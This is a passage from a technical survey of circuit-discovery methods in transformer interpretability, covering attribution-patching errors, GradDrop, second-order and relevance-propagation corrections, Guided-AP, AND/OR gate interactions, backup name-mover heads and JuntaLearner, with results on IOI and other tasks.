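The same experiments applied integrated gradients to one head at a time. With ten steps, this reduced the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18.1 to 3.3 per cent. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.8 per cent with about four times the compute. An average along one component's path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so coarse sampling can't explain the remaining error.

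### Effects beyond the repaired step

The query-key correction accounts for saturation only in the softmax directly after a query or key. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. Suppose a name mover attends almost entirely to Jessica. The correction gives the right change in attention for the name mover's own query. But the estimate for an S-inhibition head remains too small, because its gradient still passes back through the same flat softmax. Applying the correction to edges can fix the estimate for the edge from the S-inhibition head to the query, but not the scores of heads further upstream.

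Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to the downstream network's response, and propose a second-order correction for it. This finding need not contradict the success of the query-key correction, because the two studies scored different components. Kramár and colleagues included queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. Zhang and Wang mostly scored whole heads and neurons, and a head's output has already passed through its own softmax. Averaging the gradient along a component's path accounts for later nonlinearities, because each gradient runs through the whole network, but it takes more compute than patching that component exactly.

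Even a perfect estimate for every component would miss effects that appear only when several components change together. Suppose that either of the heads p and q is enough for the right answer, so that the metric is p + q − pq, with both again going from 1 to 0. Patching either head alone has no effect, as ordinary attribution patching correctly estimates, but patching both takes the metric from 1 to 0. EAP-IG gives each head −0.5, because the other head's value also falls as the prompts are blended. It would therefore detect a pair of interchangeable heads that exact patching misses when it patches one head at a time. But EAP-IG also gave each head −0.5 when both were necessary, so a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which arrangement the model uses.

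## Cancellation and curvature in the layers downstream

A component can change the metric directly, through its own term in the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read its output. If the two effects have opposite signs, they can nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues identify saturation and this cancellation as the two common sources of false negatives.

Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. The indirect route runs through softmaxes and activation functions, and its gradient estimate is 5 per cent too large in magnitude. That estimate is then −0.9975, which makes the estimated total 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If the estimate were 5 per cent too small instead, the estimated total would be 0.0975, almost twice the true value.

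The danger grows with the ratio of the direct effect to the total, which is 20 in this example. Kramár and colleagues measured this ratio in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona pair, for the three worst neuron false negatives that their remedy corrected. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for nodes with any direct effect was 0.77. At 12.2, an error of about 9 per cent in the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, indirect routes must have cancelled each other.

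### Blocking one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks part of the indirect effect so that it can't cancel the rest. For each layer ℓ, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new attribution-patching estimate Î_ℓ(n) for every node n. The final score is

score(n) = (|Î₁(n)| + |Î₂(n)| + … + |Î_L(n)|) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of layers. The sum has L terms, but dropping the layer that contains n removes the direct effect too, so the formula divides by L − 1.

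Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through layer 9. Dropping layer 9 leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.0025 again. The score is 1.025 / 11, or about 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect, but the node now ranks high enough for an exact patch to correct the score. Dropping layers helps less in deeper models, because the one useful estimate is averaged with more useless ones. With 36 layers, the score would be 0.031.

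GradDrop also raises the score of a node whose effects really do cancel, at the price of one wasted exact patch.

The forward passes don't change, so GradDrop adds only L backward passes for each prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to (L + 1)/2, since dropping a layer leaves the gradients in later layers unchanged. For 36 layers, that is 18.5 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes. GradDrop can therefore look worse than the softmax correction alone on their summary measure of compute, even where it prevents false negatives.

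Averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the need for GradDrop, because near-exact cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair and attribution patching takes absolute values before averaging. If a node's estimate is 0.0025 on one pair and 0.4 on each of nine others, its average is still 0.36.

### Adding the second derivative

GradDrop exposes hidden effects but leaves the error in the indirect estimate as it was. Zhang and Wang estimate the error itself by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change in activation, n_corr − n_clean, the corrected estimate is

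δ · ∂M/∂n + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. The new term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch.

In the earlier two-component model, the metric was M = 3a + a², and patching head A moved a from 2 to 1. The gradient of 7 gave an estimate of −7, while the exact effect was −6. The second derivative of M is 2, so the new term is ½ × (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 1, which brings the estimate to −6. The corrected estimate is exact because M is quadratic. In general, the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the patch size, so halving a small patch reduces the error to about an eighth.

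The full Hessian of a 4,096-number activation has almost 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass:

1. Compute the gradient and keep a record of how the model produced it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δ, holding δ fixed. The result is a single number.
3. Run a backward pass from that number. This gives Hδ, the Hessian-vector product.
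4. Take the dot product of Hδ and δ, and halve it.

A second derivative at the clean run also describes the model only near that run. In the softmax example, where the score difference falls from 8 to 0, the first-order estimate of the drop in attention was 0.0027. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.0134, about 1/37 of the true drop of 0.4997.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into K equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. In the softmax example, five steps give 0.476, which is within 5 per cent of the true value. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so doubling K reduces the bound to a quarter.

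### A score for doubtful estimates

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the ordinary estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Î(n)|.

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. Head A in the two-component model scores 1/7, or 0.14. The softmax example scores 4, which marks the estimate as unreliable even though one correction step barely improves it. The score can also be high when there is cancellation, as in the opening example, where it is 19 if curvature accounts for the missing 0.0475.

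In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of them, including 89 per cent of those whose estimate was wrong by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such an error, but the flag is still useful because the figures imply a rate of about 16 per cent among all components. The score performed much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

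One proposed method scores every component, flags the doubtful estimates and corrects only those. On IOI in GPT-2, this kept 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every head and used 28 per cent of the compute.

### How much the correction helps

The table gives top-5 relative error in per cent, the measure Zhang and Wang used to test GIM on the five most important heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
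|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubles with one step because the patches are too large for a single expansion. Using five steps eliminates this increase, but the result is only modestly better than ordinary attribution patching.

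The error left after correction on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Something other than curvature probably accounts for most of it, perhaps a mismatch between what the estimates and the exact patches measured. If curvature caused most of the error that remains after one step, five steps should remove nearly all of it, but on Llama-3.1-8B they reduce the error by less than two percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients run separately for each head leave an error of 40.57 per cent, almost the same as the 40.66 per cent left by five correction steps. The corrupted prompts also differed between tasks. Zhang and Wang replaced the third token with a random one for factual recall and Greater-Than, whereas the IOI prompts swapped names.

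Better estimates need not change the overall ranking much. On IOI in GPT-2, Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.568 before one correction step and 0.567 after it. The gains come from a few heads near the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 on IOI. Exact patching measures an effect of 0.765 and ranks the head seventh of 144. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small, and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would miss it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3.

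Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, but the IOI study classed it as a previous token head, whose output the induction heads use. They also label 9.9 a negative name mover and 10.7 a name mover, the reverse of the IOI study. The labels don't affect the scores, but the original role of 4.11 helps explain the underestimate. Its signal must pass through induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, each of which has a softmax, before it affects the answer.

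The main comparison omits AtP\*, which combines GradDrop with the softmax correction, because it scores different units. A smaller test on Pythia-410M includes Zhang and Wang's version of AtP\*, which reduced the error for heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, while one second-order step reduced it to 1.0 per cent. However, their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original. They say it suppresses gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, and they list it as using the same amount of compute as ordinary attribution patching, although the original runs a backward pass for every layer. The test therefore provides little evidence about AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

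### How much of the error is downstream

Zhang and Wang's central claim is that most of the error comes from the rest of the network's response to the patch, and little from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with input z and output f(z), the chain rule separates the two:

d²M/dz² = M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)².

Here M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The first product is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how much the metric depends on the neuron's output. The second product comes from everything downstream.

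In three model families, the total curvature on the left was between 2 and 66 times as large as f″(z), and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½ f″(z)δ² alone produced errors above 750 per cent. This is a weak test of a local correction because the formula leaves out M′. A neuron can have a sharply curved activation function and still hardly affect the metric, so there is little reason to expect f″(z) alone to predict the error.

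For neurons, however, other results in the same paper indicate that most of the error came from the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent for neurons scored before the function and 4.3 per cent for neurons scored after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4 and 6.2 per cent.

The claim is much safer for attention heads. A head's output comes after its own softmax, so any nonlinearity that distorts its score must come later.

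### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the single backward pass but changes what it computes. The method multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for explaining which inputs drive a network's output. LRP starts with the output and divides it among the inputs to each layer in turn, using rules meant to keep the total constant.

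A programmer can implement most of the rules by telling the backward pass to treat part of a calculation as fixed.

| Part of the model | What the rule treats as fixed | Does it match the true gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The scaling factor | No |
| GELU or SiLU activation | The fraction of the input that the function lets through | No |
| Attention | The attention weights | No |
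| Two signals multiplied together | Half of the product | No |
| Linear layer | Nothing, under the simplest rule | Yes |

Using a slope other than the gradient can help because the gradient is accurate only for very small changes. GELU multiplies its input x by a fraction Φ(x) between 0 and 1. If a patch moves x from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. The gradient at 2 is 1.085, so it predicts a fall of 2.17. The LRP rule instead uses Φ(2) = 0.977 as the slope and gets 1.95, which is exact because Φ(x) equals GELU(x) divided by x, the average slope between 0 and x.

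The rule's guarantee does not hold when the corrupted value is nonzero. For the earlier patch that moved a neuron's input from −4 to 2, the rule predicts a change of 0.0002, but the actual change is 1.95.

The rule for products is similar. If one upstream component drives both factors, and both fall from 1 to 0, the product falls by 1. The gradient estimate is 2, because it adds a fall of 1 for each factor. The LRP rule halves each contribution, so its estimate is 1. The rule for layer normalisation is the change Nanda had suggested for attribution patching.

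Fixing the attention weights is riskier because a component's score then omits any effect it has on where later heads attend. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name movers, and their scores would omit this effect. AtP\* instead recomputes the attention weights.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with the exact effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but the gains on attention outputs were smaller.

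A few very large errors can bring a correlation close to zero, so the value of 0.006 does not show that every MLP estimate was wrong. Attribution patching is known to misjudge the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small, and RelP visibly improved the scores there. Correlation also ignores scale, so RelP's correlation could be 0.956 even if every score were twice the true effect.

In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of sparse features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. It needed only two forward passes and one backward pass. The main difficulty in using RelP is choosing rules that suit each architecture. It also has no theorem relating its scores to the effects of exact patches, because LRP keeps the total constant when its coefficients multiply activations, but RelP multiplies them by *changes* in activation.

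### Learning the error from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) takes a more empirical approach. Patching a component exactly gives its true effect, and therefore the error in its estimated effect. The paper's method, Guided-AP, uses the errors on a few components to correct the estimates for the others.

For one prompt pair, Guided-AP treats the neurons of a single MLP layer as follows:

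1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch 64 exactly, drawing equally from each group.
3. Find the median error among the 64 and add it to the estimate of every neuron not patched exactly.
4. Patch the 192 largest remaining estimates exactly.

Using the median matters because a few neurons account for most of the error. If the sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median would be 0.02 and the mean 0.196, which is far too large a shift for a typical neuron. The sample must also represent the whole layer. When the researchers instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

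With the same running time, Guided-AP reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent compared with patching more of the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent.

These gains are in the accuracy of thousands of mostly tiny effects, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A shared shift also cannot show which neuron attribution patching has missed, and step 4 still relies on the original ranking. Guided-AP on a single prompt is therefore a poor remedy for false negatives.

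The version for many prompts learns a separate error for each component. Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then used them to correct each attention head's average effect on 100 new prompts without patching the new prompts. The correction reduced the error of these averages by 75 to 79 per cent for factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52 per cent for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

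A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suggest that selection bias caused the failure on IOI. They took their measurements on prompts where a head's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may not represent the errors on others.

The learned errors can also guide which heads to patch exactly, but this choice depends on more than a head's average error. If a head's estimate is too high by 1 on half the prompts and too low by 1 on the rest, its average needs no correction, yet the head is a good candidate for exact patching. Compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute, patching 16 heads per prompt chosen from the learned errors reduced the error on IOI by 12 per cent in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison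 spreads the compute for the initial measurements over 10,000 prompts.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | Compute added to attribution patching | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDrop | Opposing effects pass through different layers | One backward pass per layer, or about half that with reuse | Cancellation |
| One second-order step | Curvature at the clean run describes the whole patch | One backward pass per component | Moderate curvature |
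| Several second-order steps | The metric changes smoothly along the path | About two backward passes per step for each component | Strong curvature, including saturation |
| RelP | The rules suit the architecture | Almost none | Errors from normalisation, activation functions and products |
| Guided-AP, one prompt | Most errors share a sign and a similar size | 256 exact patches per layer in the tests | A bias shared by many components |
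| Guided-AP, many prompts | Each component's error recurs | 1,600 exact patches in the tests | A bias in each component's average |

Exact patching is a serious alternative to second-order corrections, as it is to integrated gradients. Zhang, Zheng and Wang timed second-order correction and exact patching on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, where each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. Each error below is the sum of the errors over all neurons in a layer, divided by the summed size of the true effects.

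| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP\*, then exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One second-order step on 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five second-order steps on 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches on every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

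Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. Even a single step took about eight times as long per neuron as an exact patch. When a researcher has a short list of doubtful components, patching them exactly is faster and more accurate than correcting them.

Second-order correction can save compute only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe a version that computes Hδ for all components together, using two backward passes per prompt, and then takes each component's share from the result. But each share also includes cross-terms, which measure how that component's gradient changes when the others change.

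In the earlier example with the metric p × q, the ordinary estimate of −1 for p was exact. The shared calculation adds 0.5 because q moves too, which changes the estimate to −0.5. Zhang and Wang's formal results exclude cross-terms, so it is unclear how their experiments kept each head's effect separate while using only as much compute as the shared calculation. In a model with many heads, the shared and separate calculations can differ greatly. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured curvature across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, the median head's cross-terms had a combined size 77 times that of its own curvature.

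## Interactions between components: AND, OR and backup heads

The softmax and second-order corrections are meant to match the result of an exact patch of one component. But even an exact patch can miss an important component when another one can do the same job.

### Gates with two inputs

Take two components with outputs a and b, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The earlier pair of interchangeable heads is an OR gate:

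M = a + b − ab.

Noising either input alone leaves M at 1, while noising both reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 on the clean prompt and matches the effect measured by the exact patch.

In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components, so M = ab. Noising identifies both, but denoising one at a time misses both, as noising does with an OR gate. Restoring a alone in the corrupted run gives M = 1 × 0 = 0, and the gradient with respect to a is b, which is also 0 in that run.

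In an ADDER gate, each component contributes independently, so M = a + b. Noising and denoising both find it.

| Gate | Noise one input | Noise both | Denoise one input | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

The gradient estimate is exact for every single-input patch in the table, because M is linear in a when b is fixed. The zeros arise because the effect of a depends on the value of b, not because of linearisation error.

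EAP-IG moves both inputs together and gives each a score of 0.5 in both the OR gate and the AND gate. It would also give each input 0.5 in an ADDER gate with the metric (a + b)/2, so its scores cannot distinguish the three gates.

Patching every pair of heads exactly would reveal a two-input OR gate, but a three-input gate still works when any two are patched, so finding it requires patching triples. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, while Llama-3-8B has 523,776 pairs and 178 million triples.

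### Which parts of a gate a search finds

Chen and colleagues describe circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates, treating the edges into a component as the gate's inputs. Most discovery methods use noising, so they can recover AND and ADDER gates completely but have trouble with OR gates. How much of an OR gate they find depends on what they do with an edge after testing it.

ACDC tests the edge from a first, finds no change and drops it permanently. When it tests the edge from b, a is already corrupted, so the metric collapses and ACDC keeps that edge. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the edge from a instead. EAP scores each edge while all the others stay clean, so both edges score zero. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep while penalising the size of the circuit, also tends to keep one, because losing both would change the output and keeping both would increase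 the penalty. Chen and colleagues confirmed all three outcomes in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. With denoising, the methods found OR gates completely but had trouble with AND gates.

A circuit can pass a standard test while missing some of the edges into its AND or OR gates. It needs only one edge into each OR gate to pass the faithfulness test, and only one edge into each AND gate to pass the simpler completeness test, in which the researcher removes the circuit from the model.

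The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to run the search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the results:

- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

They produce one combined circuit by adding each edge's noising and denoising effects before deciding whether to keep the edge. ACDC needs a second patched run for each edge to do this, while EAP needs only one more backward pass per prompt pair. For EAP, the combined score is twice the score from averaging the clean and corrupted gradients, a method Hanna and colleagues had tested as an alternative to EAP-IG that needs less compute.

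The gate labels are less reliable than the combined circuit. If noising keeps 1,000 edges and denoising keeps 100, most ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges. But the two searches may still stop at different effect sizes, so some edges near the cutoff probably still have the wrong label.

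On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected if EAP had missed OR gates entirely. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 30 random seeds and 5,000 edges on IOI, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by 127 for ACDC and by about 510 for Edge Pruning.

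Faithfulness improved clearly for EAP but hardly at all for ACDC or Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show the combined circuits are better, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

The IOI circuit offers some support for the gate labels. The sources of edges that the ACDC version labelled as AND usually had different roles. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. The sources of OR edges nearly always shared a role, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. The search did not use these roles, which came from the IOI study.

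### A component's own effect and its interaction

Real components do not switch neatly between 0 and 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the same problem without assuming gates. They compare four runs, in which a component n has its clean or corrupted value and the signals that bypass it come from the clean or corrupted prompt. Writing Y(bypass, n) for the metric,

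noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted),

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

Both effects are positive when n helps, so the noising effect has the opposite sign to I(n). Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the denoising effect as the component's own effect, because the bypass carries only corrupted values and so nothing from the clean prompt can combine with the component. The noising effect is then the component's own effect plus the interaction. For a in the OR gate this gives 0 = 1 − 1, and for a in the AND gate it gives 1 = 0 + 1.

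This choice of "own effect" is a convention. Starting from the noising effect instead would reverse the sign of the interaction, but the interaction would still be zero only when noising and denoising agree.

The interaction also has an exact formula in terms of curvature:

interaction = δₙᵀ H̄ δ_bypass.

Here δₙ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_bypass is the same difference for the signals that go around it, and H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the region between the four runs. The second-order correction for linearisation error, ½ δₙᵀHδₙ, contains δₙ but not δ_bypass, so it does not correct the interaction error. The OR gate has no curvature in a alone, but its mixed second derivative is −1, which gives the interaction of −1.

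The formula also implies that interactions shrink when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by noising and by denoising, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the two names swapped places, but 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. The IOI correlation with unrelated names fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For Greater-Than, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

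Some benchmarks for circuit discovery hardly test for interactions. They use small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component on any prompt pair. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these programs and still miss backups in a trained model.

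### Why the simple remedies fail on IOI

The next table shows the effects of six heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, and the effects are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Role in the IOI study | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
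| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

Noising makes the name movers look much less important than they are. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks 12th by noising. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd, because noising it slightly raises the logit difference. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

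The negative name movers may explain part of this. They suppress the name that the name movers copy, so patching a name mover can also weaken that suppression. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all three name movers, the noising effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover, changed from −1.25 to 0.27.

Denoising removes the interaction from the score, but it understates the importance of the heads that supply information to the name movers. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, while denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. Head 8.6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. The corrupted prompt contains neither Michael nor Jessica, so restoring a signal about where to attend can only shift the name movers' attention among three unrelated names.

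A researcher could almost remove the interaction by choosing nearly identical prompts. With swapped names, noising and denoising give similar rankings, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. These heads do much the same thing on both prompts because a name still repeats in the same place, so patching them changes little.

Groups of heads interact when they are patched together. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched. The 26 circuit heads form more than 67 million groups of two or more, each with its own possible interaction, which is too many to measure.

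### Backup name movers and self-repair

The IOI study found its backup heads only because the researchers knocked out the three name movers together and the model still mostly gave the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated this experiment and measured how much the eight backup heads took over. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

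In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair between whole layers during factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout. This was surprising because dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would give a model an obvious reason to learn backups.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. This could produce self-repair without any backup component. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a later MLP layer cancels a third of whatever it receives. The net contribution is 2, so removing the attention layer lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3.

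The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small do not all behave like reserves either. If a head takes over from the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for each head:

| Backup head | Noising effect, name movers intact | Growth after patching the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
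| 11.9 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | −0.015 |

Two heads, 11.2 and 10.2, account for about 80 per cent of the total growth. Head 11.2 works against the right answer in the intact model but supports it after patching. Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers have almost the same effect with or without patching, so they look more like extra inputs to an ADDER gate than like backups. The test patched in values from corrupted prompts, whereas the IOI study used averages, so the results could differ somewhat with the IOI study's method.

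MLP layers can also compensate for each other. In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Finding backups to a known set of heads

If the researcher already knows the main components, finding their backups takes only about two runs per candidate. In conditional co-ablation (CoAx), Gong and colleagues remove each candidate once from the intact model and once from a model without the main components, then rank candidates by how much the effect of removal grows. In the OR gate, with a as the main component, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1, while the effect of removing an irrelevant component stays at 0.

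With the three name movers as the main set, CoAx identified the eight documented backups with an area under the curve of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that used only the intact model, attribution patching with GradDrop, scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored just 0.758, because heads that had been important all along still ranked highly. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. A gradient version of CoAx, which compares attribution patching scores before and after the removal, scored 0.938.

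The documented backups are a favourable test for CoAx, because the IOI study chose them with a similar procedure. In 12 tests that measured repair directly, CoAx's ranking correlated positively with the measurements in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123. CoAx also needs the main set as input, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour may not have.

### Holding later components fixed

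Another way to expose a component that has a backup is to prevent the backup from responding. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch a set of components while holding some later ones at their values from before the patch. They call the held components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. Since nobody knows in advance which components to hold, they average over many random choices.

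In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. Averaging over witnesses gave the backups 0.60 and the primaries 1.16, so the primaries ranked higher, as expected.

Pinning works only if the backup changes its output in response to the patch. Suppose a later component outputs b = 1 − a and the metric is a + b. Patching a from 1 to 0 leaves the metric at 1 because b rises from 0 to 1. If b is pinned at its clean value of 0, the metric falls to 0. In the OR gate from the start of this section, b is already 1 on the clean prompt. Pinning it there leaves the metric at 1 when a changes, so the researcher has to patch a and b together.

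Pinning can also hide real effects. For example, pinning the name movers would remove most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which work through the name movers.

### JuntaLearner, a search over sets of heads

JuntaLearner, the search method in *Slaying the Hydra*, looks for sets of components that do the most damage when patched together. It gives each candidate a trainable score, with all scores equal at the start, and then works as follows:

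1. Add random noise to the scores and choose the k candidates with the highest totals.
2. Patch those k candidates together, with or without witnesses, and measure how far the metric falls.
3. Repeat this for several sets on the same prompt pairs.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
5. Reduce k in stages as training continues.
6. Rank the candidates by the gradients recorded during training, limiting the influence of any one step.

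For the OR gate, the gradient is useful here even though it was zero on the clean prompt. If a set contains a but not b, then a is already 0, so the gradient with respect to b is 1 − a = 1 and the update raises b's score. When the set contains both inputs, the gradient is 1 for each, so both scores rise.

Large sets make such combinations more likely early in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the default set sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 out of 1,024 heads. A random set of 142 has about a 1.9 per cent chance of containing a given pair of heads, compared with 0.004 per cent for a set of 7. The smaller sets are used later, when promising heads already have higher scores, and help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to share a set with them.

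*Slaying the Hydra* evaluates the finished ranking mainly with a removal score, which the paper calls *kill*:

removal score = (metric of the intact model − metric with the circuit patched) / (metric of the intact model − metric with all candidates patched).

If the metric is 3.5 in the intact model, 0.5 with every head patched and 1.1 with the circuit patched, the removal score is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. The evaluation caps scores at 1 because patching the circuit can do more damage than patching every head. In the earlier IOI experiment, patching the 26-head circuit lowered the metric by 4.75 and patching all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, which would give an uncapped score of about 1.29. A separate specificity score subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

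The table averages results over five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure also averages over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
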